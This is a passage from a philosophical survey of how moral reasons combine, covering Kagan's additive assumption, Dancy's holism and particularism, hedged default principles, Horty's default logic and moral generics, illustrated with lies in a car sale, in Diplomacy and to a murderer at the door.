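Rachels concludes that if killing is usually worse than letting die, some other feature of the killings must explain why. Kagan objects that the third step relies on what he calls the Additive Assumption, that each factor adds the same fixed amount to the total wherever it appears. Without that assumption, killing could be no worse than letting die in the bathroom cases and much worse elsewhere. And if killing seems much worse in another equally well-matched pair of cases, the same reasoning would prove that killing is worse in itself, which contradicts Rachels's conclusion.

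Self-defence helps show how this can happen. Running over a stranger to avoid wrecking your car seems much worse than letting a stranger die because the rescue would wreck it. But if a man is trying to kill you and nothing else will stop him, you may kill him. If he falls into a river while chasing you, and would attack again as soon as you pulled him out, you may let him drown. When the person who dies is an attacker, it seems to make no difference whether you killed him or let him die.

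Kagan also asked why factors should combine by addition and not, for example, by multiplication. Suppose a death counts as −10, killing multiplies this by 3, and self-defence multiplies it by 0. Killing an innocent person then scores −30 and letting one die scores −10, but killing an attacker in self-defence and letting the attacker die both score 0. Each factor still plays a constant role in this model, since killing always multiplies the score by 3, but the factors no longer combine by addition.

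A follower of Ross can reject this account of self-defence and say that killing an attacker is still somewhat worse than letting him die. On this view, we overlook the difference because the need to survive outweighs the reasons against both. This is a reasonable reply if we are asking which acts are permissible. It is less convincing if someone who has killed in self-defence has no more to regret than someone who left the attacker in the river, and people's intuitions about that probably differ.

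Contrast arguments about lying have the same weakness. A Diplomacy player might win a province by a lie or by a silent feint, with the same effect on the rival, and neither seems worse. By Rachels's reasoning, lying is therefore never bad in itself, and the seller's lie about the gearbox is wrong only because of its other features. This reasoning assumes that lying has the same weight in a sale as in a game, which is the point in dispute. Ross's example of the 1,001 units is also a matched pair, but his case against Moore requires only that promises sometimes matter apart from their results. For the stronger claim that they always do, he appeals to self-evidence.

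### What addition requires

Brown thinks that Kagan's fallacy should really be called the "Naive Additive Fallacy". In the naive version of additivity, the value of two claims being true together is the sum of their separate values:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

The value of "X and Y" cannot always be v(X) + v(Y). If Y is the same claim as X, then "X and Y" is just X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and everything has a value of zero. The sum counts the same thing twice. Even "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each implies that she is virtuous or happy. Brown therefore adds up only parts that do not overlap, and proves that we can always assign them values that give the right totals.

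His method works for the sale and the game, where each part rules out exactly one of the four acts. "It is not a lie in the sale" gets +4, "it is not candour in the sale" gets −1, "it is not a lie in the game" gets −3, and "it is not candour in the game" gets −1. The last three are true of the lie in the sale, which therefore scores −1 − 3 − 1 = −5. The lie in the game scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and candour scores 0 in both settings.

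Additivity in this sense does not rule out any pattern of scores, so Brown concludes that it is not significant for the value of situations. But nobody thinks that the fact that an act is not a lie in a game is a reason worth −3 against it. Brown's proof gets these numbers by working backwards from the totals, and Brown himself finds it very implausible that value comes from such parts. Ross needs parts that explain why an act is right or wrong, such as "is a lie" and "saves a life", and the proof does not supply them.

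Keeling argues that the additive model fails even in ordinary cases where reasons seem to add up. Sometimes we should act only if two factors are both present. A witness should testify that she saw the defendant plotting against the state only if that is both honest and just, and it might be unjust if the state is illegitimate. In other cases either factor is enough. If you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people, you should give because you promised, and you should also give because it is kind. Keeling scores a factor as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and says we may act if the weighted sum is above zero. When either factor is enough, both of these must hold:

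w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ > 0

Adding the inequalities gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. Equal weights solve this problem if a sum of exactly zero is also good enough. But then the cases that require both factors become impossible, because both sums would have to be below zero, so no single threshold works for both kinds of case.

One natural repair is to add a constant to the sum. Keeling objects that the constant would have to differ between the two kinds of case, and that it does not correspond to anything we think about when deciding. But in some of his own examples, it could clearly correspond to the price of a plant or the time spent in a shop. He says you should buy a certain plant only if it needs little watering and also flowers in summer, and that you should go into a shop if it sells either the baked beans or the purple scarf on your list. If each feature of the plant and each item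 on the list is worth 3, the plant's price −5 and the time in the shop −1, then one item justifies going into the shop, but only both features together justify buying the plant. Keeling's proof assumes that any other considerations balance exactly, so these numbers do not refute it. But they suggest that the dilemma applies to few real choices.

Tucker keeps addition but gives up constant weights. Dancy had complained that reasons are not like things on a kitchen scale, where a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever we put beside it. Tucker replies that physical weight also depends on context, since objects weigh less in space than on Earth. He gives each reason a default weight, which it has apart from any context, and an embedded weight, which it has in a particular situation. Only embedded weights are added. Suppose helping Bert or Ernie is worth 10 when only one of them can benefit,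 but helping both is worth 18. Tucker explains this apparent failure of addition by saying that each benefit reduces the other's embedded weight to 9, and 9 + 9 = 18. Similarly, being a lie could have a default weight of −5 and an embedded weight of +2 in a game of Diplomacy.

The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that this makes it too easy to explain away counterexamples, because we can always choose weights that give the answer we want. Tucker answers that we have to choose them for many cases at once. If an agreement to allow lying changes the weight of a lie in Diplomacy, it should do the same in other games, and perhaps between two hardened negotiators. This is a fair reply, but it supports his way of assigning weights more than it supports addition, which Brown showed can fit any set of scores. Ross's followers and Tucker can both add up reasons, but they disagree about whether a lie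 has the same weight in Diplomacy as in a car sale.

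## The view that a reason can lose its force or change direction

Jonathan Dancy agrees with Ross that many kinds of fact can count for or against an act, but he denies that each kind always counts the same way. The fact that a statement is a lie may count against it in a car sale, be irrelevant in Diplomacy, and count in its favour in some other game. Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. Atomism is the opposite view, that a feature that counts for or against an act in one context counts the same way in every context. Holism is Dancy's main argument for particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles. Some critics accept that holism may be true but reject particularism.

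### From belief to action

Dancy begins with reasons for belief. His example is a person who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red to her and red things look blue. The more clearly something looks red to her, the surer she can be that it is blue. An atomist might say that its looking red is still a weak reason to believe it is red, and that her knowledge of the drug outweighs this reason. But weak reasons usually add up, so a second look in better light should then give her a little more evidence for red. It makes her surer of blue instead, so there seems to be no evidence for red for her knowledge of the drug to outweigh.

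Reasons for action can vary in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may not when someone breaks a bad law in protest. Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a puzzle about promises. Suppose I promise not to keep my next three promises. When I make the next one, does having promised give me a reason to keep it, a reason to break it, or no reason at all?

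Dancy sees no cause to think that moral reasons work differently from other reasons. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if those reasons had their own logic. Critics object that consistency requires rational people to treat a feature as the same reason wherever it occurs. Dancy replies that beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together, and that nobody has shown why consistency in ethics should require more.

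Dancy also asks how an atomist could know that a reason never varies. Ross thought that once we see a feature count in favour of one act, we can see that it must do so everywhere. The usual explanation is that a relevant feature would decide the matter if it were the only relevant feature. But that is true of any feature, so the explanation is empty. Changing "the only relevant feature" to "the only feature" doesn't help, because no act could be kind and have no other features. Dancy compares this test to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the pitch.

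### How a context acts on a reason

In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy describes someone who ought to do something because she promised to. Nobody forced her to promise, she is able to do it, and there is no stronger reason against it. Of these facts, only the promise is a reason to do it, which Dancy calls a favourer. Her freedom and her ability are enablers, meaning that if either were missing, the promise would give her no reason. The absence of a stronger reason has a different role, since a promise still counts for something when a stronger reason defeats it.

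Other facts change how much a reason counts. If a woman is in trouble, that is a reason to help her. The reason is stronger if I am the only other person around and weaker if the trouble is all her own fault. Dancy calls the first fact an intensifier and the second an attenuator. Neither fact would be a reason to help her if she were not in trouble.

The same roles apply to lies:

| Role | Effect on the reason against lying | Example |
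|---|---|---|
| Enabler | The reason depends on it | The car buyer has not agreed to let the seller lie |
| Disabler | Removes the reason | The Diplomacy players have agreed to allow lies |
| Intensifier | Strengthens the reason | The buyer cannot check the gearbox herself |
| Attenuator | Weakens the reason | The buyer's mechanic has already inspected the car, so she hardly relies on the seller |

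The killer at the door is harder to classify. Garrett Cullity, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), treats the killer's purpose as a disabler. He thinks that we should avoid deceiving people because we should respect their pursuit of their own ends, and that the killer's end deserves no respect. Ross would say that the reason not to deceive the killer remains, but that saving a life outweighs it. One could also call the killer's purpose an attenuator, if the householder still has a slight reason to be truthful to him.

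It is more doubtful whether the fact that something is a lie can ever be a reason to say it. Dancy thinks it is one in the game Contraband, because a player who doesn't lie a lot spoils the game. McKeever and Ridge (2007) object in *Turning on Default Reasons* that some lies help a player to win and others don't. Her reason to tell a particular lie is that it will help her win or make the game more fun, never that it is a lie. The same is true of a poker player, who bluffs to increase her expected winnings. This seems right, at least for a player who is trying to win. In Diplomacy, then, the agreement probably disables the reason against lying without turning it into a reason to lie.

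Dancy may have more categories than he needs. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, argues that enablers and intensifiers play the same role, since both are irrelevant alone but strengthen the support that another fact provides. Attenuators do the reverse. This simpler scheme still distinguishes the fact that is a reason from the facts that only affect it, and Dancy's argument depends on that distinction.

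### From holism to particularism

Dancy's argument, put together from several places, runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons for belief and ordinary reasons for action can lose their force or change direction.
2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons.
3. So moral reasons can lose their force or change direction too.
4. A moral principle identifies a feature that always settles the verdict, or at least always counts the same way.
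5. If moral reasons can vary, nothing ensures that there are enough such features for moral judgment to rest on.
6. People nevertheless manage to judge acts right and wrong.
7. So moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles.

The conclusion leaves open whether there are any moral principles. Dancy used to go further. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, quotes his admission that he had sometimes been "rash enough" to claim that holism makes principles impossible. But the weaker conclusion, that moral judgment is possible without principles, may be too weak. Chappell, reviewing *Ethics Without Principles* in 2005, points out that it is also possible to drive from Mexico to Alaska in reverse gear. We want to know whether people can judge well without principles.

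The word "can" in the third step is also ambiguous. Strong holism is the view that every reason can vary, and weak holism is the view that only some can. Dancy's examples establish at most the weak version. Cullity defends a form of weak holism and thinks the strong version is obviously false. His counterexample is making other people suffer for your own enjoyment. Even if you had to hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, he says, it would be wrong to do it for fun. To find more reasons that don't vary, he suggests taking a feature that does, such as enjoyment, and describing one of its bad forms.

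Dancy can accept that a few reasons are constant, meaning that they count the same way in every case. He claims that a reason does not have to be constant to be a reason, and that morality does not rest on the constant ones. A generalist, who thinks moral judgment depends on principles, can reply that it rests on exactly those constant reasons. For example, Dancy may have a reason to go to London today because his son is expecting him, and the same fact might give him no reason on another day. But on Ross's view, the reason comes from Dancy's promise to go, and a promise always gives some reason to keep it.

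Roger Crisp instead treats the virtues as the central reasons, so that an act's being honest, just or thoughtful always counts in its favour. Dancy answers that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. The example is effective against the claim about considerateness, but it is harder to think of an act whose injustice does not count against it. Dancy adds that finding some constant reasons would not be enough, since a generalist must also explain why morality needs them.

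### Whether the conditions belong to the reason

Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have all argued that reasons seem to vary only because we describe them too briefly. On their view, the full reason against the seller's remark might be that it is a lie to someone who has not agreed to allow lies and is not planning a murder. This reason is absent in Diplomacy and in the case of the murderer at the door, so it doesn't lose its force there, and it counts against a lie wherever it is present.

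Cullity sets out three arguments for full reasons of this kind. The first is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough to ensure that there is a reason, and being a lie is not enough, since some lies have nothing against them. Raz argues that nothing about value is arbitrary, so something must explain why a lie matters in one case and not in another. He thinks this explanation must be among the reasons for or against the act, because it bears on how we should judge it. Crisp argues that we can already explain the difference in terms of the virtues. Lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, and when it is wrong, its dishonesty is the ultimate reason.

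Dancy replies that a full reason of this kind is not really a reason. Adding that nobody forced us to make a promise rules out something that would have stopped the promise from counting, but it adds nothing in favour of keeping it. After enough additions, the description is guaranteed to contain a reason, but that reason is still the promise. Similarly, if the buyer complains that the seller lied to her, she doesn't strengthen her complaint by adding that she is not a murderer.

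Cullity supports Dancy with a point about explanation. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard normally flower before the grape harvest, but this year they did not, and birds ate a lot of the grapes. The lack of flowers may help to explain the damage. But if the trees never flower before the harvest, it would be odd to mention the lack of flowers, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. In general, the absence of something that would have prevented an event is not always part of the event's explanation. Cullity thinks the same is true of reasons, because a reason must be something a rational person could act on. His reason for going to the pub is that he would enjoy it. He would not go if the enjoyment were sadistic, but the fact that it isn't sadistic is not part of his reason for going.

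Cullity answers Raz by pointing out that a fact can be part of one reason without being part of another. Malice is not part of the reason for doing enjoyable things, but it is part of the reason against doing malicious ones. Similarly, the killer's purpose is not part of the reason against lying to a car buyer, but it is a very good reason to obstruct the killer. Cullity answers Crisp by arguing that people in ordinary situations act on simpler reasons than honesty or prudence. Crisp also faces the difficulty of explaining why the lie in Diplomacy is not dishonest, which is much the same question as why it does not count against the player.

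The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different worry from A. W. Price. If reasons contain all their conditions, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful that people ever act for such reasons. It would also be easy to say that a reason never varies if it rarely recurred. But Price also sees an advantage for the atomist. According to Hooker's introduction to a 2013 collection of essays on Dancy, Price notes that if some conditions do belong inside the reason, it is less plausible that further facts could always cancel or reverse it.

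Dancy is probably right about how people talk, but Crisp's side can answer that people leave out the obvious parts of a reason, as they do in most explanations. Both sides can agree on which lies people have a reason not to tell, so they cannot settle what that reason is from the cases alone.

### Principles that list the conditions

Other generalists accept holism and say that it does not threaten principles. They put the conditions into the principle instead of the reason. One such principle might be "The fact that a statement is a lie counts against it, unless the hearer has agreed to allow lies or wants the truth in order to commit a murder." This principle may need more exceptions, but it shows how a reason can vary according to a fixed rule. If it were true, holism would be true of lying, and there would still be a principle about lying. The fourth step of Dancy's argument would then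 be false, because a principle does not have to identify a feature that always counts the same way.

More generally, Schroeder points out that for any feature, we can divide possible cases into those where it is a reason for an act, those where it is a reason against, and those where it is neither. A feature varies if its cases fall into more than one group, but a simple generalisation might still describe the division. Even Kant arguably held a view like this about happiness. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of him, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

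Dancy accepts that holism and principles are logically compatible, but says that, given holism, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". If reasons do not need to follow a pattern, it would be a coincidence if they followed one that we could write down. Whether they do depends partly on how complicated the exceptions are. But generalists have pointed out that such a pattern would be a coincidence only on some views of what goodness is. Suppose that to be good is to be a pleasure that is not malicious. Then pleasure is good only when it is not malicious, and this principle is no more an accident than the principle that triangles have three sides.

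Chappell turns the charge of coincidence against particularism. If every act of killing an innocent person has something against it, then either this is an astonishing coincidence or there is a reason for it that we can state as a rule. A particularist could deny that every such act has something against it, but few people would want to.

Schroeder thinks that Dancy's real target is narrower than principles in general. Ross held that nothing could be a reason unless some things were reasons in themselves, whatever the circumstances. Dancy rejects this, but a theory can be general without it. For example, people who believe that wrong acts are wrong because God forbids them have one explanation for every wrong act, yet on their view no act is wrong in itself, since God might not have forbidden it. If Schroeder is right, holism is a serious challenge to Ross but leaves many other general theories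 untouched. Schroeder also complains, in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), that particularists stress holism without being able to explain it.

### Cruelty and shoelaces

Particularists sometimes make holism sound more sweeping than it needs to be. The philosopher Margaret Little wrote that any feature may matter morally in the right story, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week", and Dancy wrote that there is no limit to the number of properties that can matter. A utilitarian could agree, since shoelace colour might affect someone's happiness or be the subject of a promise. McKeever and Ridge argue that to disagree with utilitarians, particularists must mean that shoelace colour can be a reason directly, as pain can. On that view, cruelty and shoelace colour differ only in how often circumstances make them count. McKeever and Ridge say that this would "flatten the moral landscape",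 and most particularists agree that there must be a deeper difference.

Dancy's answer is that some reasons, called default reasons, "arrive switched on". Cruelty, for example, counts against an act unless something switches it off, and when it does count, we need no further fact to explain why. Shoelace colour counts only if something switches it on. A feature can be a default reason in only one direction. If pain counts against an act, that needs no explanation, but if it counts in favour, something has to explain why, such as its being part of an athletic achievement.

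McKeever and Ridge first object that every reason depends on some enabler, because nobody has a reason to do what she cannot do. Dancy can set aside conditions like this, which apply to all reasons alike. Their main objection concerns the rest. Suppose that exactly two things can stop pain from counting against an act: that it is part of an achievement, and that it is a deserved punishment. Then pain counts against an act only if it is neither, and "it is neither" is an enabler. In general, if a reason has disablers D₁ to Dₙ, it also has the enabler

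not-D₁ and not-D₂ and … and not-Dₙ

So any reason that something could switch off also needs an enabler, something that switches it on. Only reasons that never vary need no enabler, but Dancy wanted default reasons to include some that can vary.

A defender of Dancy could use Cullity's point about the vineyard to argue that the absence of a disabler is not usually part of the explanation. But this depends on what is normal. McKeever and Ridge imagine crab-like creatures whose shells protect them so well that they feel pain only when they compete in sports. These creatures would probably not treat pain as a default reason against an act. McKeever and Ridge therefore accept default reasons only in the modest sense of reasons that people can take for granted in conversation because everyone knows they usually apply. In that sense, cruelty is a default reason for us and shoelace colour is not,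 though shoelace colour would be one in a world where it usually mattered. Other philosophers have tried to give defaults a firmer basis by treating moral principles as generalisations that allow exceptions.

Alan Thomas, in *Practical Reasoning and Normative Relevance* (2007), accepts that the moral landscape is flat, meaning that any feature can be a reason in some context. Hicks (2014) has a better reply in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*. Holism implies that features that are sometimes reasons can vary in force or direction, but not that every feature is sometimes a reason. An endless list of exceptions would not imply this either, since an infinite list can leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out 7. Particularists can also agree with utilitarians that shoelace colour matters only through its effects on other things, since the two views still differ on much else.

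Her reply has drawbacks, as Hicks recognises. If shoelace colour never matters morally, that is itself an exceptionless generalisation, and some particularists may not want to accept even that one. The reply also means giving up Little and Dancy's more dramatic claims, though that is probably no great loss.

### Trusting a particularist

Hooker's worry is more practical. As Chappell explains it, most people use principles such as "keep your promises" and expect others to do the same, and a complex society depends on people knowing what to expect of one another. A car buyer who learns that the dealer is a particularist might reasonably wonder whether he will decide that lying about the gearbox isn't wrong in her case.

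Dancy replies that we can trust most people to act rightly without principles, just as we trust them to act sensibly without principles of rationality. Chappell compares Gerry, who follows principles, with Patty, who judges each case correctly. We have to know Gerry's principles to predict what he will do, and how reasons work to predict what Patty will do. Chappell still thinks Gerry is easier to predict, because for Patty almost any fact might count for or against an act, and others have to work out which.

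People are also good at finding excuses for what they want to do. Chappell thinks that one point of a rule is to end this kind of reasoning, as when someone says, "I won't tell lies to my own husband", and refuses to discuss it further. Dancy answers that a particularist can be just as firm about a particular case, and that a principle someone refuses to give up may be mistaken. Both points are fair, but neither helps the buyer much, because she has to decide whether to trust the dealer before she knows how he will judge her case.

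Even if the objection succeeds, it may show only that people should teach and follow principles. Chappell allows that particularism might be true but bad to publicise, as some philosophers have said of utilitarianism. Stephen Darwall accepts holism but objects to particularism itself. He argues that a moral obligation is something for which people can hold one another accountable, and that this requires rules everyone can know. On his view, the buyer can blame the seller only if the seller broke a rule he should have known. Dancy could reply that fair blame requires public rules but that an act can be wrong without them. He would then have to reject Darwall's account of obligation, on which an act can be wrong only if someone could fairly be blamed for it.

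## The view that moral principles hold by default

Some philosophers agree with Dancy that there may be nothing against telling a lie in a game, but still think "lying is wrong" is a true principle that helps explain why the seller's lie is wrong. They think the principle holds by default, meaning it applies unless something about the case prevents it. Many generalisations outside ethics work like this. Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* gives the example "Ravens are black", which people don't abandon when they see an albino raven.

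It is hard to say what counts as an exception to a moral principle that holds by default. "Lying is wrong unless something prevents it from being wrong" would be true whatever morality was like. A list of exceptions would be more informative, but Väyrynen doubts that anyone could finish one, and even a finished list would not explain why those cases are exceptions.

### Privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little start from sentences such as "Fish eggs turn into fish". This is true even if predators eat most of the eggs, so it can't be a claim about how often something happens. Lance and Little take it to describe what fish eggs do in privileged conditions, the ones that reveal what a fish egg is. They think moral principles work in the same way:

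In privileged conditions, for any act x, if x were a lie, x would be wrong.

In other conditions a lie may not be wrong, and the difference in conditions explains why. On Väyrynen's summary of their view, Diplomacy players do nothing wrong by lying because they agreed to allow it, and they made that agreement in circumstances where lying counted against an act as usual. The exception therefore depends on the rule, because an agreement about how to play would be worth very little if people could freely lie when making it.

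In *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, Tsu (2009) argues that the comparison with fish eggs fails. Biologists can put the eggs in a tank without predators or pollution and watch them become fish. Lies can't be isolated this way in a "moral laboratory", because every lie has a liar, a motive, a hearer and consequences. Any of these can affect whether the lie is wrong, and removing them all would leave no lie to examine.

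Tsu also thinks the phrase "privileged conditions" makes the principle either unsupported or empty. If these are the conditions that reveal the nature of lying, we need a reason to think wrongness is part of its nature. If they are just the conditions in which lying is wrong, the principle means only that lying is wrong where it is wrong. Lance and Little reply that someone who understands a thing can tell the conditions apart in practice, just as people who understand matches don't try to strike them under water. Tsu answers that this skill does not show which conditions are privileged. The inhabitants of a sunken Atlantis could treat water as the privileged condition for matches and dry land as the exception, and they would still strike matches only on dry land.

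The laboratory objection seems too strong. A tank still provides a suitable context for an egg, which needs water and oxygen, and perhaps an ordinary conversation does the same for a lie. But we would then need to know why a conversation is suitable and a game is not. Väyrynen likewise complains that Lance and Little treat this as a basic fact about lying and don't explain it further.

### A clause saying that nothing else matters

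Richard Holton begins with a problem about logic. Suppose someone argues that lying is wrong, that the householder's answer to the killer is a lie, and that the answer is therefore wrong. The conclusion no longer seems to follow once we add the premise that the lie will save a life. Yet in ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid.

Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, solves this with a clause he calls "That's it". It says that there are no further facts and principles that would overturn the verdict. His own examples are about killing and theft, but the argument against the seller would go like this:

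1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and That's it, you may not tell it.
3. That's it.
4. So you may not tell this.

All the premises are true in the sale case. In the case at the door, the argument is still valid, but its third premise is false, because there is a further fact (the lie saves a life) and a further principle (you may lie to save a life). The clause covers every possible exception without naming any. It is also a real claim, since people often reach bad moral conclusions by overlooking something relevant.

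In his exchange with Cullity, Holton uses the clause to defend what he calls principled particularism. Cullity and Holton describe this as the view that no finite set of principles gives the right verdict in every case, but each right verdict follows from some true principle. Holton compares this with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, yet each truth follows from some set. Nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn. Since holism is compatible with principles, Holton thinks particularists also need to claim that the relevant moral considerations never run out.

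The "That's it" clause can protect a false principle from counterexamples. The seller's lie ought to refute the false principle "If something is a lie, and That's it, you must tell it." But a defender could cite the principle "If something is a lie, and grass is green, and That's it, you may not tell it." Because this second principle includes a further fact and has the opposite verdict, the defender can claim that "That's it" is false in the first, so the seller's lie doesn't refute it. Holton answers that a genuine moral principle has no idle conditions, such as the one about grass, though he admits that the details still need work.

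Horty has complained that nobody could check that such an open-ended clause is true. Holton accepts that his principles are not a procedure for reaching decisions. He thinks they help people confirm a judgment they have already made and justify it to others, as a judge does in a written opinion. Dancy objects that the account cannot accommodate contributory reasons, an objection Holton mentions but does not settle. This matters for the three cases because "That's it" is false both at the door and in the game, so we cannot tell from the argument's failure whether the reason against lying was outweighed or disabled.

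### What makes a lie bad

Väyrynen asks why being a lie counts against an act, when it does. He calls the answer the "normative basis" of the reason, and he builds it into the principle:

Something's being a lie is always a reason not to do it, provided that the lie has whatever feature makes lying something to avoid.

The principle does not identify the feature, so people with different moral theories can accept it. Väyrynen illustrates this with two simple theories. On the first, lies are bad because they weaken the useful practice of trusting what people say; on the second, because the hearer is owed the truth. The seller's lie is wrong on both theories. Lying in Diplomacy is not wrong on the first theory if the players trust each other as much as ever after the game, or on the second because the players consented.

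The killer is not owed the truth either, since he would use it to commit a murder. Reaching this result from the theory about trust takes a longer argument. If there were a reason to be honest with people who plan to harm the innocent, anyone could create a duty of honesty by forming such a plan and asking a question. Such a practice would hardly be beneficial, so lying to the killer does not weaken a beneficial practice. On either theory, the reason against lying to him is disabled, not merely outweighed, though another theory about why lies are bad might imply that it remains.

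This account has the advantage of using the same feature to explain both the rule and its exceptions. An ordinary conversation is a privileged condition for lying because lies told there have the feature that makes lying bad. The account also does not depend on how common the exceptions are. Väyrynen imagines a "Mad Max world" in which most killings are necessary self-defence. The principle against killing would still be true there, and would help explain why most killings were not wrong.

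People can use such a principle without fully understanding its basis. Someone may be sure that censoring the press is wrong without a settled view of why free expression matters. Similarly, a player with only a rough idea that lies betray trust can see why she may lie about her fleet to an experienced rival but not to a newcomer who thinks promises count.

But if this feature fully explains why lying is wrong, it is unclear why we still need a principle about lying. Suppose lies are wrong because they betray trust. A lie that betrayed no trust would then be harmless, and an honest act that betrayed trust would still be wrong, so the real principle seems to be about betrayal. Väyrynen accepts that some principles fail for this reason, but replies that being a lie can still be a derivative reason against an act, because lying may be a way of betraying trust. Crisp, who thinks dishonesty is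 the ultimate reason against a lie, could accept that reply and still say that his own principle is more basic.

Particularists also object that lying may be bad for one reason in a car sale, for another between friends and for a third in court, in which case no single feature makes lies bad. Väyrynen discusses the same problem for promises, and answers that the sentence "Promises ought to be kept" would then express different principles in different contexts. This works if there are two or three kinds of promise, but if every new setting needed its own principle, his view would be hard to distinguish from particularism. He also allows that the basis of a principle may itself have exceptions. For example, lies may be bad because they undermine the hearer's autonomy, but some hearers may deserve to have their autonomy undermined. Something would then have to explain those exceptions too.

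### Horty's default logic

None of these accounts gives a general method for working out what follows when several default principles apply at once. John Horty, a philosopher and logician, has developed one from default logic, a system created by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. A default is a rule of the form "if X, then Y" that can have exceptions. In the standard example, birds fly by default, so if we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we conclude the opposite, because the default that penguins don't fly has higher priority.

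In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty explains how defaults provide reasons. A default is triggered when its "if" part is true, and the fact that makes it true is then a reason for the conclusion. A triggered default is defeated when a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion. One default can also exclude another, which prevents it from being triggered. For example, an object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red. If a more reliable friend says that it isn't, her statement defeats the default. If the viewer has taken a drug that makes everything look red, the drug excludes the default, so the red appearance is no reason to believe anything about the object's colour.

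Five defaults are enough for the running cases:

- GAIN: if a statement would benefit the speaker, make it.
- LIE: if a statement is a lie, don't make it.
- LIFE: if a statement would save a life, make it.
- PACT: if the players have agreed to allow lies, exclude LIE.
- NOVICE: if the hearer doesn't know about the agreement, exclude PACT.

LIFE has priority over LIE, and LIE has priority over GAIN.

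| Case | Triggered defaults | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | GAIN, LIE | LIE defeats GAIN | Don't lie |
| Door | LIE, LIFE | LIFE defeats LIE | Lie |
| Game | GAIN, PACT | PACT excludes LIE | Lie |
| Game with a newcomer | GAIN, LIE, NOVICE | NOVICE excludes PACT, so LIE defeats GAIN | Don't lie |

The logic gives the same verdict at the door and in the game, which is to lie, but for different reasons. At the door, LIE is triggered and then defeated. The fact that the answer is a lie still counts against giving it, and only something as important as a life can justify it. In the game, LIE is never triggered, so the prospect of winning a province is enough, though GAIN would be too weak to defeat LIE if it were triggered. The logic therefore distinguishes a reason that is outweighed from one that is disabled, even when the verdict is the same. It also handles the newcomer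 the way Horty handles an antidote to the drug, which excludes the default about the drug and makes the red appearance a reason again.

Whoever writes the defaults sets their priorities. Kant would rank LIE above LIFE, and the same logic would then forbid the householder's lie. If the householder cannot rank the two defaults, there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in favour of lying and one against. She has two conflicting duties if she ought to do whatever at least one set supports, and no duty either way if she ought to do only what every set supports. In *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book of the same name, Thomason (2012) reports that Horty considers both approaches viable. Defaults can also set priorities, so the ranking may change from one context to another.

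A default can be excluded while a weaker one still applies. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should now obey the captain, although a captain's orders are weaker than a major's. Dancy and Schroeder both suggest something like treating an excluded reason as one whose weight has fallen to zero, and Horty once built a theory in which exclusion meant having a priority below some threshold. He gave it up as a general account because it implies that excluding a default also excludes every weaker one. In Diplomacy, for example, the agreement excludes LIE but not the weaker default GAIN. With the ranking unchanged, the threshold theory would exclude both, and the player would no longer have a reason to try to win.

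The running cases are also relevant to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism, because the reason against lying varies between them although all five defaults are general rules. Like the generalists who put conditions into their principles, Horty concludes that holism does not establish particularism, and Thomason describes his position as more moderate than Dancy's. Dancy could reply that somebody wrote PACT and NOVICE only after judging the cases without them, and that the next odd case might need another rule. This is a fair point about where the rules came from, but it does not rescue the argument from holism, which was meant to cast doubt on principles however people discover them.

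### Moral principles as generics

Linguists call sentences such as "Tigers have stripes" generics. They express a generalisation without specifying how many cases it covers, and a few exceptions do not make them false. Väyrynen notes that "Lying is wrong" is naturally read as a generic, and that it could be true even if few lies were wrong. Ravi Thakral goes further and proposes that moral principles are generics.

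If moral principles hold by default, a principle can be true and still not settle a particular case. We can know that tigers have stripes without being certain that the tiger in front of us has them. Similarly, a Diplomacy player could not decide whether to lie about her fleet just from knowing that lying is wrong. The principle could still be useful for teaching children and for knowing what to expect of strangers.

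Adam Lerner and Sarah-Jane Leslie argue that people easily mistake true generics for universal rules that are false. They draw on experiments in which adults often accepted the sentence "All ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. People seem to judge this universal sentence by thinking of the generic one, "Ducks lay eggs", which is true. Someone who finds it obvious that lying is always wrong may be making the same mistake. This is a reason for caution when a philosopher claims that an exceptionless principle is self-evident, as Ross did about his prima facie duties. But these experiments show only how the mistake could arise, and Kant, for example, considered the case of lying to a murderer at the door and still thought the lie was wrong.

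The proposal also leaves open what makes a moral generic true. "Tigers have stripes" is true partly because of tigers' biology, and "Lying is wrong" would need a comparable explanation. Väyrynen's normative basis is one candidate, though he does not rely on any particular theory of generics.

### Recognising an exception

In the worked example, somebody had to notice that the players had agreed to allow lies and see that this mattered. Otherwise, the player's lie would have come out as wrong, because LIE would have defeated GAIN as it did in the sale. Default logic gives the conclusions that follow from a description of a case, but it provides no way to check whether the description leaves out something important. Holton's account has the same limit, since a person who overlooks the agreement will wrongly believe that "That's it" is true.

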